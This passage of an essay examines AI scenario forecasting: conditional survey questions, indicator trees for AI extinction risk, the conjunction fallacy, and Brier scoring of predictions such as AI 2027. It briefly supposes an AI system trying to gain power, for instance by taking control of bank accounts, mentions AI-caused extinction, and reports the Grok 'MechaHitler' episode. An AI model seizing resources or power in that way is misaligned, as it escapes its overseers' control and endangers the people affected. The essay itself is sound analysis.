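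We can check whether each policy's forecast effects on participation and growth are consistent. Under rapid progress, participation is about 60% without any of the policies, so one extra percentage point means 1.7% more workers. If labour accounts for 60% of output, that raises GDP by about 1%, or 0.2 percentage points a year over five years, which matches the retraining forecast. The same calculation for the basic income gives a loss of about 0.4 points a year, but economists forecast no loss. Perhaps they expect mostly part-time and low-paid workers to leave, or expect the payments to increase spending. The median forecasts for growth and participation may also have come from different economists.

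These effects are small for such a survey to detect. The median economist forecast 3.0% growth under rapid progress with none of the policies in place, compared with 3.3% in the main part of the survey, which left policy open. The policies can't explain much of that gap, because economists gave none of them more than a 15% chance. The same group's answers to two similar questions therefore differ by more than the effect of retraining. Part of this noise should cancel out, since a respondent who is too pessimistic about growth will be too pessimistic both with and without the policy.

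Each estimate also covers a complete package, including the tax. Economists who opposed the basic income objected that it would weaken the incentive to work and that the 15% value-added tax would slow the economy. The survey doesn't show whether a basic income funded by a tax on AI profits would do better or worse. The 2030 figures also don't show how well a basic income would work after AI had replaced most workers, because even under rapid progress, economists expect nearly as many people to be working or looking for work in 2030 as today.

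Karger and colleagues cite causal evidence on a related policy, from a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) of an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The study used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below an eligibility cut-off, who should otherwise be similar. The programme shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. Economists nevertheless expected more generous unemployment insurance, another of the six policies, to have no effect on growth or participation. Both results can be right, because unemployed people who are looking for work already count as part of the labour force, so finding a job sooner doesn't raise participation.

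Researchers cannot use an eligibility cut-off to study rapid AI progress, because it will arrive in the whole economy or not at all, so forecasters have to imagine the comparison. They would also have to do this for the conditional questions about investment and diplomacy that Sarma and colleagues recommend. A government may invest more in AI because it fears that a rival is ahead, so forecasters would need the same instruction to ignore the reasons for the decision.

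### Signs that a scenario is on its way

For some purposes, planners don't need to know what causes what. For example, a government with five scenarios for 2030 may want to know in 2027 which one is coming. In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed working backwards from each scenario to a cluster of questions about the next few years, chosen so that the answers together show which future is becoming more likely. Forecasters can put probabilities on these questions immediately, so planners don't have to wait for the events.

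Suppose planners give rapid AI progress a 14% chance, as the economists did, and choose the question "Will job advertisements for junior programmers fall by a third by 2028?" They think this has a 60% chance if rapid progress is on its way and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the advertisements do fall, the probability of rapid progress becomes

(0.14 × 0.6) ÷ (0.14 × 0.6 + 0.86 × 0.2) = 33%

A second sign of the same strength would raise it to 59%, but only if the two signs are independent in each case. If the second question is about advertisements for junior web designers, the two answers will nearly always match, and the probability should stay close to 33%. Ten questions about office jobs may provide little more information than one.

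The advertisements are a good indicator of AI progress even though they don't cause it. If a government forced companies to keep advertising, AI would improve just as fast, but the planners would lose their warning.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute, which led the 2026 survey and where Tetlock also works, tested a more systematic way of finding such questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers first asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate considerably. Some of those chances assumed that an earlier event in the chain had happened, so the answers formed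 a branching tree.

The researchers turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to change her estimate of the probability of extinction.

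A simplified version, which uses only the average size of the change, shows why dramatic events can score badly. Take a forecaster who gives some disaster a 10% chance:

| | Ordinary event | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster if it happens | 14% | 60% |
| Chance of disaster if it doesn't | 6% | 9.5% |
| Average change in her forecast | 4 points | 1 point |

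The dramatic event would change her mind completely, but it almost certainly won't happen, and its absence tells her very little. If she learned for certain whether the disaster would occur, her forecast would move by 18 points on average (by 90 points 10% of the time, and by 10 points the other 90%). The ordinary event therefore gives her 22% of the most she could learn, and the dramatic one about 6%.

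McCaslin and colleagues used a similar percentage to compare 13 of the questions from their interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. For questions due between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

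The ninefold difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the popular questions were hardly informative. The best of them scored 0.28% of the maximum, while the best interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34%. The comparison also favours the interviews because they were designed to find signs of extinction, whereas people on forecasting websites mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake.

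More seriously, all the scores depend on how eight people think they would change their minds. Someone may expect to double her estimate after a disaster, then find reasons not to change it when the disaster happens. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this as the questions start to resolve in 2030.

They also found that experts learned more from questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had made AI follow human intentions, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. But all the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk or from their training. It is similarly difficult to separate the effects of the boom from those of AI.

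The third most informative question overall was about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. High revenue would suggest that AI was powerful and in wide use. It might also help make AI more powerful by paying for research, but the score doesn't distinguish a cause from a sign. A government that wanted to know whether taxing the revenue would make people safer would have to ask that as a separate question.

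An event can even raise the forecast risk while lowering the actual risk. One forecasting question was whether developers would have to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it had tried to gain power, for instance by taking control of bank accounts. News of such an incident would reasonably make a forecaster more worried, because it would show that AI systems do try to gain power. But the incident might also frighten governments into strict regulation, leaving the world safer than if the same dangerous systems had gone unnoticed. Someone who used the tree as a list of things to prevent might wrongly try to keep such incidents quiet.

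The full procedure took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend a shorter version with one or two questions from each interview. They put some of the results online in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), where the public can forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and the chance of extinction with and without each indicator. The series runs until 2100.

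### Putting both kinds of link on one map

The groups at Threshold 2030 drew causal diagrams and wrote forecasting questions, but a diagram is more useful if its boxes contain the forecasts. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes software that lets a user place forecasts, events and policies on a map and draw the causal links between them. AI helps write the questions and suggests links the user may have missed, and forecasting bots can supply probabilities. Metaculus claims the bots are nearly as accurate as its own community of forecasters.

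Radiant is still a prototype. Its early users include Renaissance Philanthropy and a study group at ARIA, a British research funding agency that also helped pay for it. They use it to look for bottlenecks in neglected areas of research, such as bioengineering. Consulting clients of Metaculus have used Radiant to map job losses from AI.

A map can distinguish what AI causes from what it only signals if the map includes their common causes. If a user drew the boom with arrows to both AI and growth, and entered a growth forecast for each of the four combinations of boom and AI, the software could in principle calculate both the 1.6-point difference and the one-point effect. If she left out the boom, the map would overstate AI's effect, because the full 1.6 points would be attached to a single arrow from AI to growth. Suggestions from AI might help users notice a missing common cause, which is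 easy to overlook.

A box with two yes-or-no causes needs four conditional forecasts to cover every combination, and one with five causes needs 32. Few experts will give 32 careful answers about a single outcome, so a user has to leave out some causes, assume that the causes' effects add up, or let the bots fill in the numbers.

Maps may be most useful for finding out why people disagree. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests that a reader can borrow the structure of another person's map, enter her own probabilities and see the resulting forecast. If two people agree on every arrow but differ in one number, they know what to argue about. If one of them instead wants to add a boom to the map, they have found a disagreement that comparing their final forecasts would not have revealed.

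There is some evidence that structured interviews produce better questions, but Metaculus offers no evidence that using Radiant improves people's forecasts or decisions. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving half of a group of planners a map and the other half the same forecasts in a plain list, then asking everyone which policies would change the outcome. The test should include a few strong indicators that aren't causes, to see whether the map's arrows help people distinguish indicators from causes or lead them to assume that every link is causal.

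## Do detailed stories distort probability judgments?

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. For example, the forecast "AI pushes unemployment above 10% by 2032" is more probable than "AI agents replace most call-centre staff in 2028, other employers follow, and unemployment passes 10% by 2032", because AI could also push unemployment that high in other ways. Many readers would still find the detailed forecast easier to believe, because it explains how unemployment could get that high.

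### The path and the destination

Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of all six is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26

A reader who finds every step likely can easily conclude that the whole story is likely too, although there is a 74% chance that at least one step won't happen.

The full story may still be the most likely single path. With an 80% chance of success at each step, the chance that events first depart from the story is 20% at the first step, 16% (0.8 × 0.2) at the second, and lower at each later step. No particular failure is as likely as complete success, so someone who looks for the most probable way the story could fail will still find the story more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave this as one reason not to rely on scenarios for estimating probabilities. People who judge by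 stories tend to overrate an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underrate one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure.

Multiplying the steps can also mislead in the other direction, because 26% is the probability of the path, not of the destination. Suppose the six steps end in mass unemployment, and there are three other routes to it, each with a 15% chance and independent of the rest. The probability of mass unemployment is then

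1 − (0.74 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) = 0.55

A critic who multiplied the probabilities of the steps and concluded that mass unemployment had only a one-in-four chance would be badly wrong, even if every number in the story were correct.

Critics can also make the path look too unlikely. The 80% for each later step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A critic who judges the later steps without that assumption may give each only 60%, which lowers the product to 6%. The product also falls, to 7%, if a critic splits each step in two but still gives every half 80%. The story hasn't changed, so each half-step should get about 89%.

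In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance and, under that scenario, gave a 14% chance that labour force participation would be below 45% in 2050. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 2% chance of both. The overall chance of participation falling that low, by any path, must be at least as high and could be a good deal higher, because it could also happen under moderate progress or for reasons unrelated to AI.

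### Forecasters who rated more as likelier

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year.

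The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion, more than three times as high. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil. They put the chance of a 30% drop in American consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic price rise at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

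A sample of 245 students responded similarly. One group estimated a 2.2% probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, while another estimated a 3.1% probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

The conjunction fallacy is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. No individual forecaster in Istanbul committed it, because each saw only one version of the question. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland could reasonably raise her estimate of a diplomatic break after reading about one. On that view, the forecasters who saw the short question overlooked a way the break could happen, and the story helped the others by describing it. The two groups' average estimates can't both be good, but the experiment doesn't show which was worse.

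Other experiments showed both versions to the same person. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for the tennis champion Björn Borg by likelihood, supposing he reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% ranked losing the first set but winning the match as more likely than losing the first set. In a separate group of 56, nearly all agreed that if Borg lost the first set and then won the match, he had still lost the first set, which confirmed that people understood the wording.

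People also make this mistake when choosing between bets, so a misunderstanding of the word "probable" cannot fully explain it. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another added a green at the start. The longer sequence can appear only if the shorter one does too, but 65% of those playing for real money chose it, probably because its mix of colours looked more like the die's.

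People more often make the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone when a plausible causal link connects the two. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and that the first probability, which is higher, then raises their estimate for the pair.

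This finding is awkward for conditional scenarios, where experts estimate exactly that higher figure. An expert may correctly estimate a 50% chance that unemployment would pass 10% if AI could do all office work. A reader who remembers the 50% but forgets the "if" will greatly overestimate the story's probability.

Unexpected details may be the most persuasive. In a problem about a smuggler under police investigation, one group of students ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than another group ranked "killed one of his employees". Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely and doesn't come to mind unprompted. Good scenario writers look for causes with these qualities.

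### Imagining an outcome and splitting it up

A story can affect judgement even if it contains no argument. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game.

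Some students also had to explain the event they imagined, but this made no difference to the effect. Carroll attributes the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if it comes to mind easily. A worldbuilder may make a future seem more likely just by making it vivid, even without claiming that it will happen.

However, the predictions that students in the football study made of the team's season record didn't differ. Perhaps people think about past seasons instead of the scene they imagined when they predict a quantity. One null result can't establish that, but it would be useful to know because many AI forecasts are about quantities.

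Splitting an outcome into parts can have a similar effect. According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. They weigh the evidence that comes to mind for a description against the evidence for its alternative:

judged probability = support for the outcome ÷ (support for the outcome + support for the alternative)

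Suppose a forecaster is asked whether AI will cause a recession by 2030. Using invented numbers, she finds 2 units of support for it and 8 against, so she answers 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. She is then asked whether AI will cause a recession by 2030 through mass layoffs, a crash in technology shares or some other route. Each route brings reasons to mind. If support rises to 3.5 and the 8 units against stay the same, her answer rises to 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, although both questions cover the same futures.

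Splitting the alternative has the opposite effect. If the question instead lists ways the economy could keep growing, or ways something other than AI could cause a recession, support for the alternative might rise from 8 to 12. Her answer would then fall to 2 ÷ 14, or 14%. *Support Theory* reported experiments that confirmed both effects, which were weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

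When there are three or more possible outcomes, the same habit can push their combined probability above 100%. Suppose each of three outcomes has 3 units of support when named, but any two have only 4 when grouped as "something else". Each outcome then gets 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 43%, and the three add up to 129%.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years testing political experts' predictions, tried scenario exercises on them and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Bryan Caplan summarised the findings on Econlib (2006).

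Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and for Canada the average expert's total was 158%. Tetlock thought that as the experts explored more specific ways the country might break up, they found it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

The exercise also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the 158% total, which would be wrong whatever happened to Canada. Because Canada stayed together, anything that made its break-up seem more likely was bound to make forecasts less accurate. If Tetlock had run the exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, it might have made forecasts more accurate.

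The scenarios distorted judgments most among specialists in the country concerned who were also "foxes", Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, but in this case hedgehogs were protected because they dismissed the odd scenarios. According to Econlib, it isn't hard to make people too open-minded. That is worrying for AI workshops, because their organisers prefer to invite open-minded specialists.

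### When stories help

The case for scenarios rests on forecasts that give a range. An 80% range should contain the true figure eight times out of ten, but people are often overconfident and choose ranges that are too narrow. In 1993, the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker reported experiments in which scenarios led people to widen such ranges.

Suppose a budget official is 80% confident that annual growth will be between 1.8% and 2.6%. She reads one scenario about an AI boom and another about a slump after companies stop building data centres, and widens her range to between 0% and 5%. This is probably an improvement if her earlier 80% ranges contained the true figure only half the time, but the new range is too wide if they contained it eight times out of ten. A wider range is also less informative, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable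 than one of 3% to 12%, although the second is more likely to be right.

Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results conflict less than they seem to. In both, people took neglected possibilities more seriously after thinking about scenarios. This improves people's judgments if they had given those possibilities too little weight, and makes them worse otherwise. The form of the question also matters, because people can widen a range at both ends without contradicting themselves, but can't do the same when raising the probability of every competing outcome.

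The choice of stories probably matters too. Carroll's students each imagined a single outcome and then judged it more likely. The official read about both a boom and a slump, so she had less reason to shift her central estimate. If she had read only about the boom, she might have moved her whole range upwards without widening it.

More stories aren't necessarily better, because people also notice how hard it is to think of them. Psychologists asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six judged themselves more assertive, because the others had struggled to think of twelve. Workshop participants who have to list ten ways AI could cause a recession might similarly come to think that a recession is unlikely.

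No published experiment appears to have tested how reading or writing an AI scenario changes people's probability judgments. Tetlock (2025) has co-authored work on how beliefs change in debates about AI risk, but debating an opponent is very different from reading or writing a story. The modest forecasts at Threshold 2030 may suggest that writing about mass unemployment didn't greatly raise attendees' forecasts. But all the attendees took part in the writing, so we can't tell whether their forecasts would have been even more modest without it.

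The older experiments can't settle whether detailed stories make AI forecasts worse, because people may also err by imagining too little. Forecasters in 1982 knew what a break in diplomatic relations looked like, but nobody has seen an economy in which machines do most office work. Some critics think economists forecast modest growth because they haven't seriously pictured such an economy. If those critics are right, a vivid story could correct the economists' forecasts or overcorrect them.

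### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to record a forecast before reading the scenario and another afterwards. Stastny and Lehner used this design with intelligence reports in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and asked experienced analysts to infer the probability each text implied. The analysts also gave their own probabilities before and after reading. The main purpose was to compare the reports with a prediction market, but the design would suit AI scenarios well because it separates what a story implies from what its reader believes.

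Comparing a reader's forecasts from before and after reading a story shows how much her estimate changed, but not whether the change was justified. It may be justified if she can name something she learned, such as a bottleneck in electricity supply. If she can only say that the future now feels more real, she should probably return to her earlier estimate. People may also stick to their first answer to look consistent, which would make the story's effect seem smaller than it is.

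Giving rival scenarios equal detail has some experimental support, since people judge an outcome less likely when the alternative is split into specific possibilities. A planner who writes ten pages about an AI boom should therefore write ten about an ordinary decade, although this is hard to do well because slow AI adoption and growth near 2% provide little plot. The remedy also has a limit, because Tetlock's experts considered many futures and came to see all of them as more likely.

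So the probabilities need to add up to 100%. Take an invented expert on Canada:

| | Before the scenarios | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 75% | 70% | 44% |
| One province leaves | 15% | 50% | 32% |
| Canada breaks up entirely | 10% | 38% | 24% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Scaling the expert's probabilities to total 100% still leaves a united Canada at 44% instead of 75%, because the stories inflated the dramatic outcomes more than this one. It would be better to show her that her probabilities total 158% and ask her to revise them, much as Karger and colleagues invited respondents to revise inconsistent answers. Even questions with only two possible answers need this check. Support theory predicts that the two probabilities will total 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found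 totals both above and below that.

The clearest evidence for any remedy concerns the wording of questions. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Small changes to these questions greatly reduced the share of students who gave the second a higher figure:

| Version of the question | Students who made the mistake |
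|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with an extra question about how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with the extra question | 11% |

A statistics course helped about as much as the extra question. In the original version, 28% of advanced students who had taken such a course made the mistake.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when problems are worded as frequencies. Collins examines this claim in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. In the table, asking about 100 men removes much of the error, but a quarter of the students still answered incorrectly.

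An AI survey could copy both changes. It could ask respondents to imagine 100 futures that begin today, then say how many include AI replacing most call-centre staff, how many include unemployment passing 10%, and how many include both. The comparison is imperfect because respondents have to make up the futures, whereas the 100 men in the health survey could exist and someone could count them. But respondents could still see that the third number can't be larger than either of the others.

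The best way to measure a story's influence is to randomly assign half of the forecasters to read the scenario and the other half to see only the question. The people who wrote the scenario shouldn't be in either group, because experiments on imagined events suggest that repetition strengthens the effect, and a team that has worked on one future for a year has imagined it many times. This design needs many forecasters. Karger and colleagues had 69 economists, so each group would contain about 35, and only a large difference between the groups would stand out from ordinary disagreement.

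General training may also help. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a lesson on common errors of judgement, which took less than an hour, in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The lesson improved the accuracy of forecasts by 6% to 11%. It covered many errors at once, so the result doesn't show whether trained forecasters would be less swayed by a good story.

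## Can these exercises be scored, and how have the early ones done?

Researchers could measure how much training improved geopolitical forecasts because the forecasters had stated probabilities for events that then either happened or didn't. Many scenarios can't be scored this way. In 2003 a consulting firm wrote a scenario of sudden climate change for a planning office in the US Defense Department. In the scenario, Europe has cooled by 6°F by 2020, and shortages of food, water and energy have turned 400 million people into migrants. Europe didn't cool, but the scenario can't be scored as a forecast because, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review from the US Climate Change Science Program, the firm had offered a plausible worst case and hadn't suggested how likely it was.

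### Should a scenario carry a probability?

According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Pierre Wack insisted that Shell's scenarios have no probabilities, because numbers made them look like the forecasts he wanted managers to stop relying on. Planners who followed him added that managers given probabilities would prepare for the most likely scenario and neglect the rest, even though an unlikely one might ruin the company. They also found that teams could usually agree that a scenario was plausible but rarely agreed on how likely it was.

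Shell's planners still judged how likely their scenarios were. Wack recalled that in 1972 one family of scenarios emerged as the most likely, and that his team wrote others to show managers how improbable their expectations were. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required large oil finds in every promising region. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If there were four regions and the finds were independent, the chance of large finds in all four would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%.

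Climate researchers had the same argument in 2001, after an international panel published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions without probabilities. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

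The emissions scenarios were published without probabilities, but *Global-Change Scenarios* found that many later users supplied their own, either by counting the scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. A reader who counted the British government's five AI scenarios equally would give Take-Off a 20% chance. That number would reflect only the office's decision to write one scenario at the highest level of capability and two at each of the others.

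Millett adds that managers tend to favour scenarios that make their company look good, and that asking them for probabilities makes them explain their assumptions. He draws on more than 100 scenario projects, though he also made his living from a method that uses probabilities. Even he recommends probabilities only for organisations that are comfortable with them.

The case for assigning probabilities also depends on the scenario's content. *Global-Change Scenarios* finds it strongest when the main output is one quantity, and weakest for detailed stories whose boundaries nobody can define. This seems true of AI scenarios too. Forecasters can assign a probability to "GDP growth above 5% in 2030", but it is hard to say how far events could differ from *AI 2027* before they counted as a different story.

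Sometimes planners need only a rough probability. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, suggest starting with a policy and asking in which futures it would do badly. Suppose a $10 billion retraining system would save a government $50 billion if AI displaces office workers quickly, and nothing otherwise. On average, the system pays for itself if the chance of rapid displacement is above 20% (10 ÷ 50). Two officials who put the chance at 30% and 60% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both estimates favor the system. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 15% and 25%, which fall on either side of the threshold. Lempert and colleagues concede that this approach is subjective too, because someone has to choose which policies and models to consider.

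AI exercises have split along the same lines. Respondents to the 2026 survey are asked for probabilities, while Korinek and colleagues and the Government Office for Science leave them out. *AI 2027* falls in between because it is a prediction but gives no probability for the story as a whole. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the writers wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

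### How a score works

The Brier score measures the error of a probability forecast:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public statements, includes one that is easy to score. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, so his score is

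(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and a forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. If a model had solved one, McLau would have scored 0.16.

The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose an economist believes that rapid AI progress has a 14% chance. If she reports 14%, she expects a score of

(0.14 × 0.86²) + (0.86 × 0.14²) = 0.12

If she exaggerates and reports 40%, her expected score rises to 0.19. Rounding down to zero raises it to 0.14.

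One score is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten. This problem affects the whole 2026 survey, because its panel will decide only once which scenario came closest. If the panel doesn't choose rapid progress, the economists who gave that scenario the lowest probabilities will get the best scores, even if the correct probability was 14%.

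### Scenarios that never happen

The median economist in the survey forecast growth of 3.3% a year to 2029 if AI progress is rapid. If the panel decides that progress was moderate, nobody can score that forecast, because its condition wasn't met. On average, the economists thought there was an 86% chance that progress would not be rapid. A forecaster could therefore predict 20% growth under rapid progress and probably never be scored on it.

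The forecast for whichever scenario the panel chooses can still be scored. The overall forecast will be scored whatever happens, but a respondent can get it right by making two mistakes that cancel out, for example by expecting AI to improve too fast and to affect the economy too little.

An economic model is easier to test in one respect, because its makers can later enter what really happened. Suppose that by 2030 AI affects 40% of tasks, people use it for 30% of the instances, and the gain each time is 0.50 in logarithms. This matches none of the scenarios published by Korinek and colleagues, but their productivity rule still gives a prediction:

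0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.036

The rule is hard to score because it predicts how much more productive the economy is than it would have been without AI, and nobody can observe an economy without AI. An error of half a percentage point a year in forecasting that economy's growth would add up to about 1.8% between mid-2026 and 2030, more than the whole GDP gain in the modest scenario.

Checking the inputs one by one can be more informative. In the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* on the forum LessWrong, a reader quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive. According to the retrospective, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% annual improvement compounds to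 a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. Checking only her predicted date would mean waiting decades and might never reveal the mistake.

### AI that fits two scenarios

The survey's rapid scenario includes both AI that surpasses all paralegals and freelance programmers and robots that can assist in any home. By 2030 the AI could exist without the robots. The panel would then have to choose the closest scenario overall, and reasonable experts might disagree.

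Take a respondent who predicts exactly this mixture. She expects the panel to call it moderate, so she gives moderate progress 70%, rapid 20% and slow 10%. With three outcomes, her score is the sum of the squared errors. If the panel chooses moderate, she scores

(0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.14

If the committee chooses rapid, she scores 1.14. She has foreseen the technology perfectly in both cases, but most of her score depends on how the committee weighs robots against office work. Separate questions about programming, office work and robots would avoid this problem, but the researchers would then have more than three combinations to ask about.

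Even a one-sentence prediction can be hard to judge. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no chatbot incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had provoked some of this behaviour but not all, and the story's authors list it as a potential counterexample without deciding whether it is one. Another LessWrong reader pointed out that claims about whether an AI system shares human goals can't be graded until something goes wrong.

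### Forecasts that change the outcome

A good warning can score worse because people act on it. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that unemployment among office workers will pass 10% by 2030. The government is alarmed and pays firms to keep their staff, and unemployment peaks at 8%. The forecasters get a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A rival who said 5% gets 0.0025, even though the government acted because of the 30% forecast.

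Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, consider this kind of reaction largely impossible to predict. The forecasters could instead estimate the risk assuming the government does nothing new, but if the government then acts, nobody can score this conditional forecast either.

*Global-Change Scenarios* gives this problem less weight. It argues that a forecast of global emissions could affect the outcome only if it strongly influenced its readers and they could influence the whole world's emissions. The review also doubts that attaching a probability makes much difference, because a scenario without one can alarm people too. The first argument is weaker for AI because a handful of companies build the most advanced systems. A forecast that persuaded two or three of them to speed up or slow down could change when the predicted event happens.

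### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

In early 2026 AI Futures Project checked its own story's predictions for 2025 against what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the story's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The group later raised its estimate of the pace to about 75%.

These percentages measure how fast reality moved compared with the story, not the share of predictions that were correct. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion by June, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. By a simple count of months, the increase took six months instead of two, so reality moved at a third of the predicted pace.

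The individual results varied widely:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% by mid-2025 |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead over other American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Personal-assistant agents | Available, but struggling to get widespread use | The same |

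The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the results. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. A direct average of all 15 predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53%. The graders prefer the category average because they consider computing power less central than what AI can do with it. That is sensible, but they chose the method after the results were in.

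Measured by the length of coding task it can complete, AI is progressing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical path in the April 2025 model. Compared with the graph published at the time, which contained an error, the figure is 0.66.

Another prediction concerned "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. Its pace scored only 17%. When a critic raised this figure at Second Thoughts, one of the graders replied that it was low mainly because the group had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not of how quickly it was rising. The evidence on the level of uplift is poor. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, while Anthropic's technical staff later reported that AI doubled their coding output. AI Futures Project thinks that even doubling coding speed would speed up research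 by much less, because researchers still have to wait for computers.

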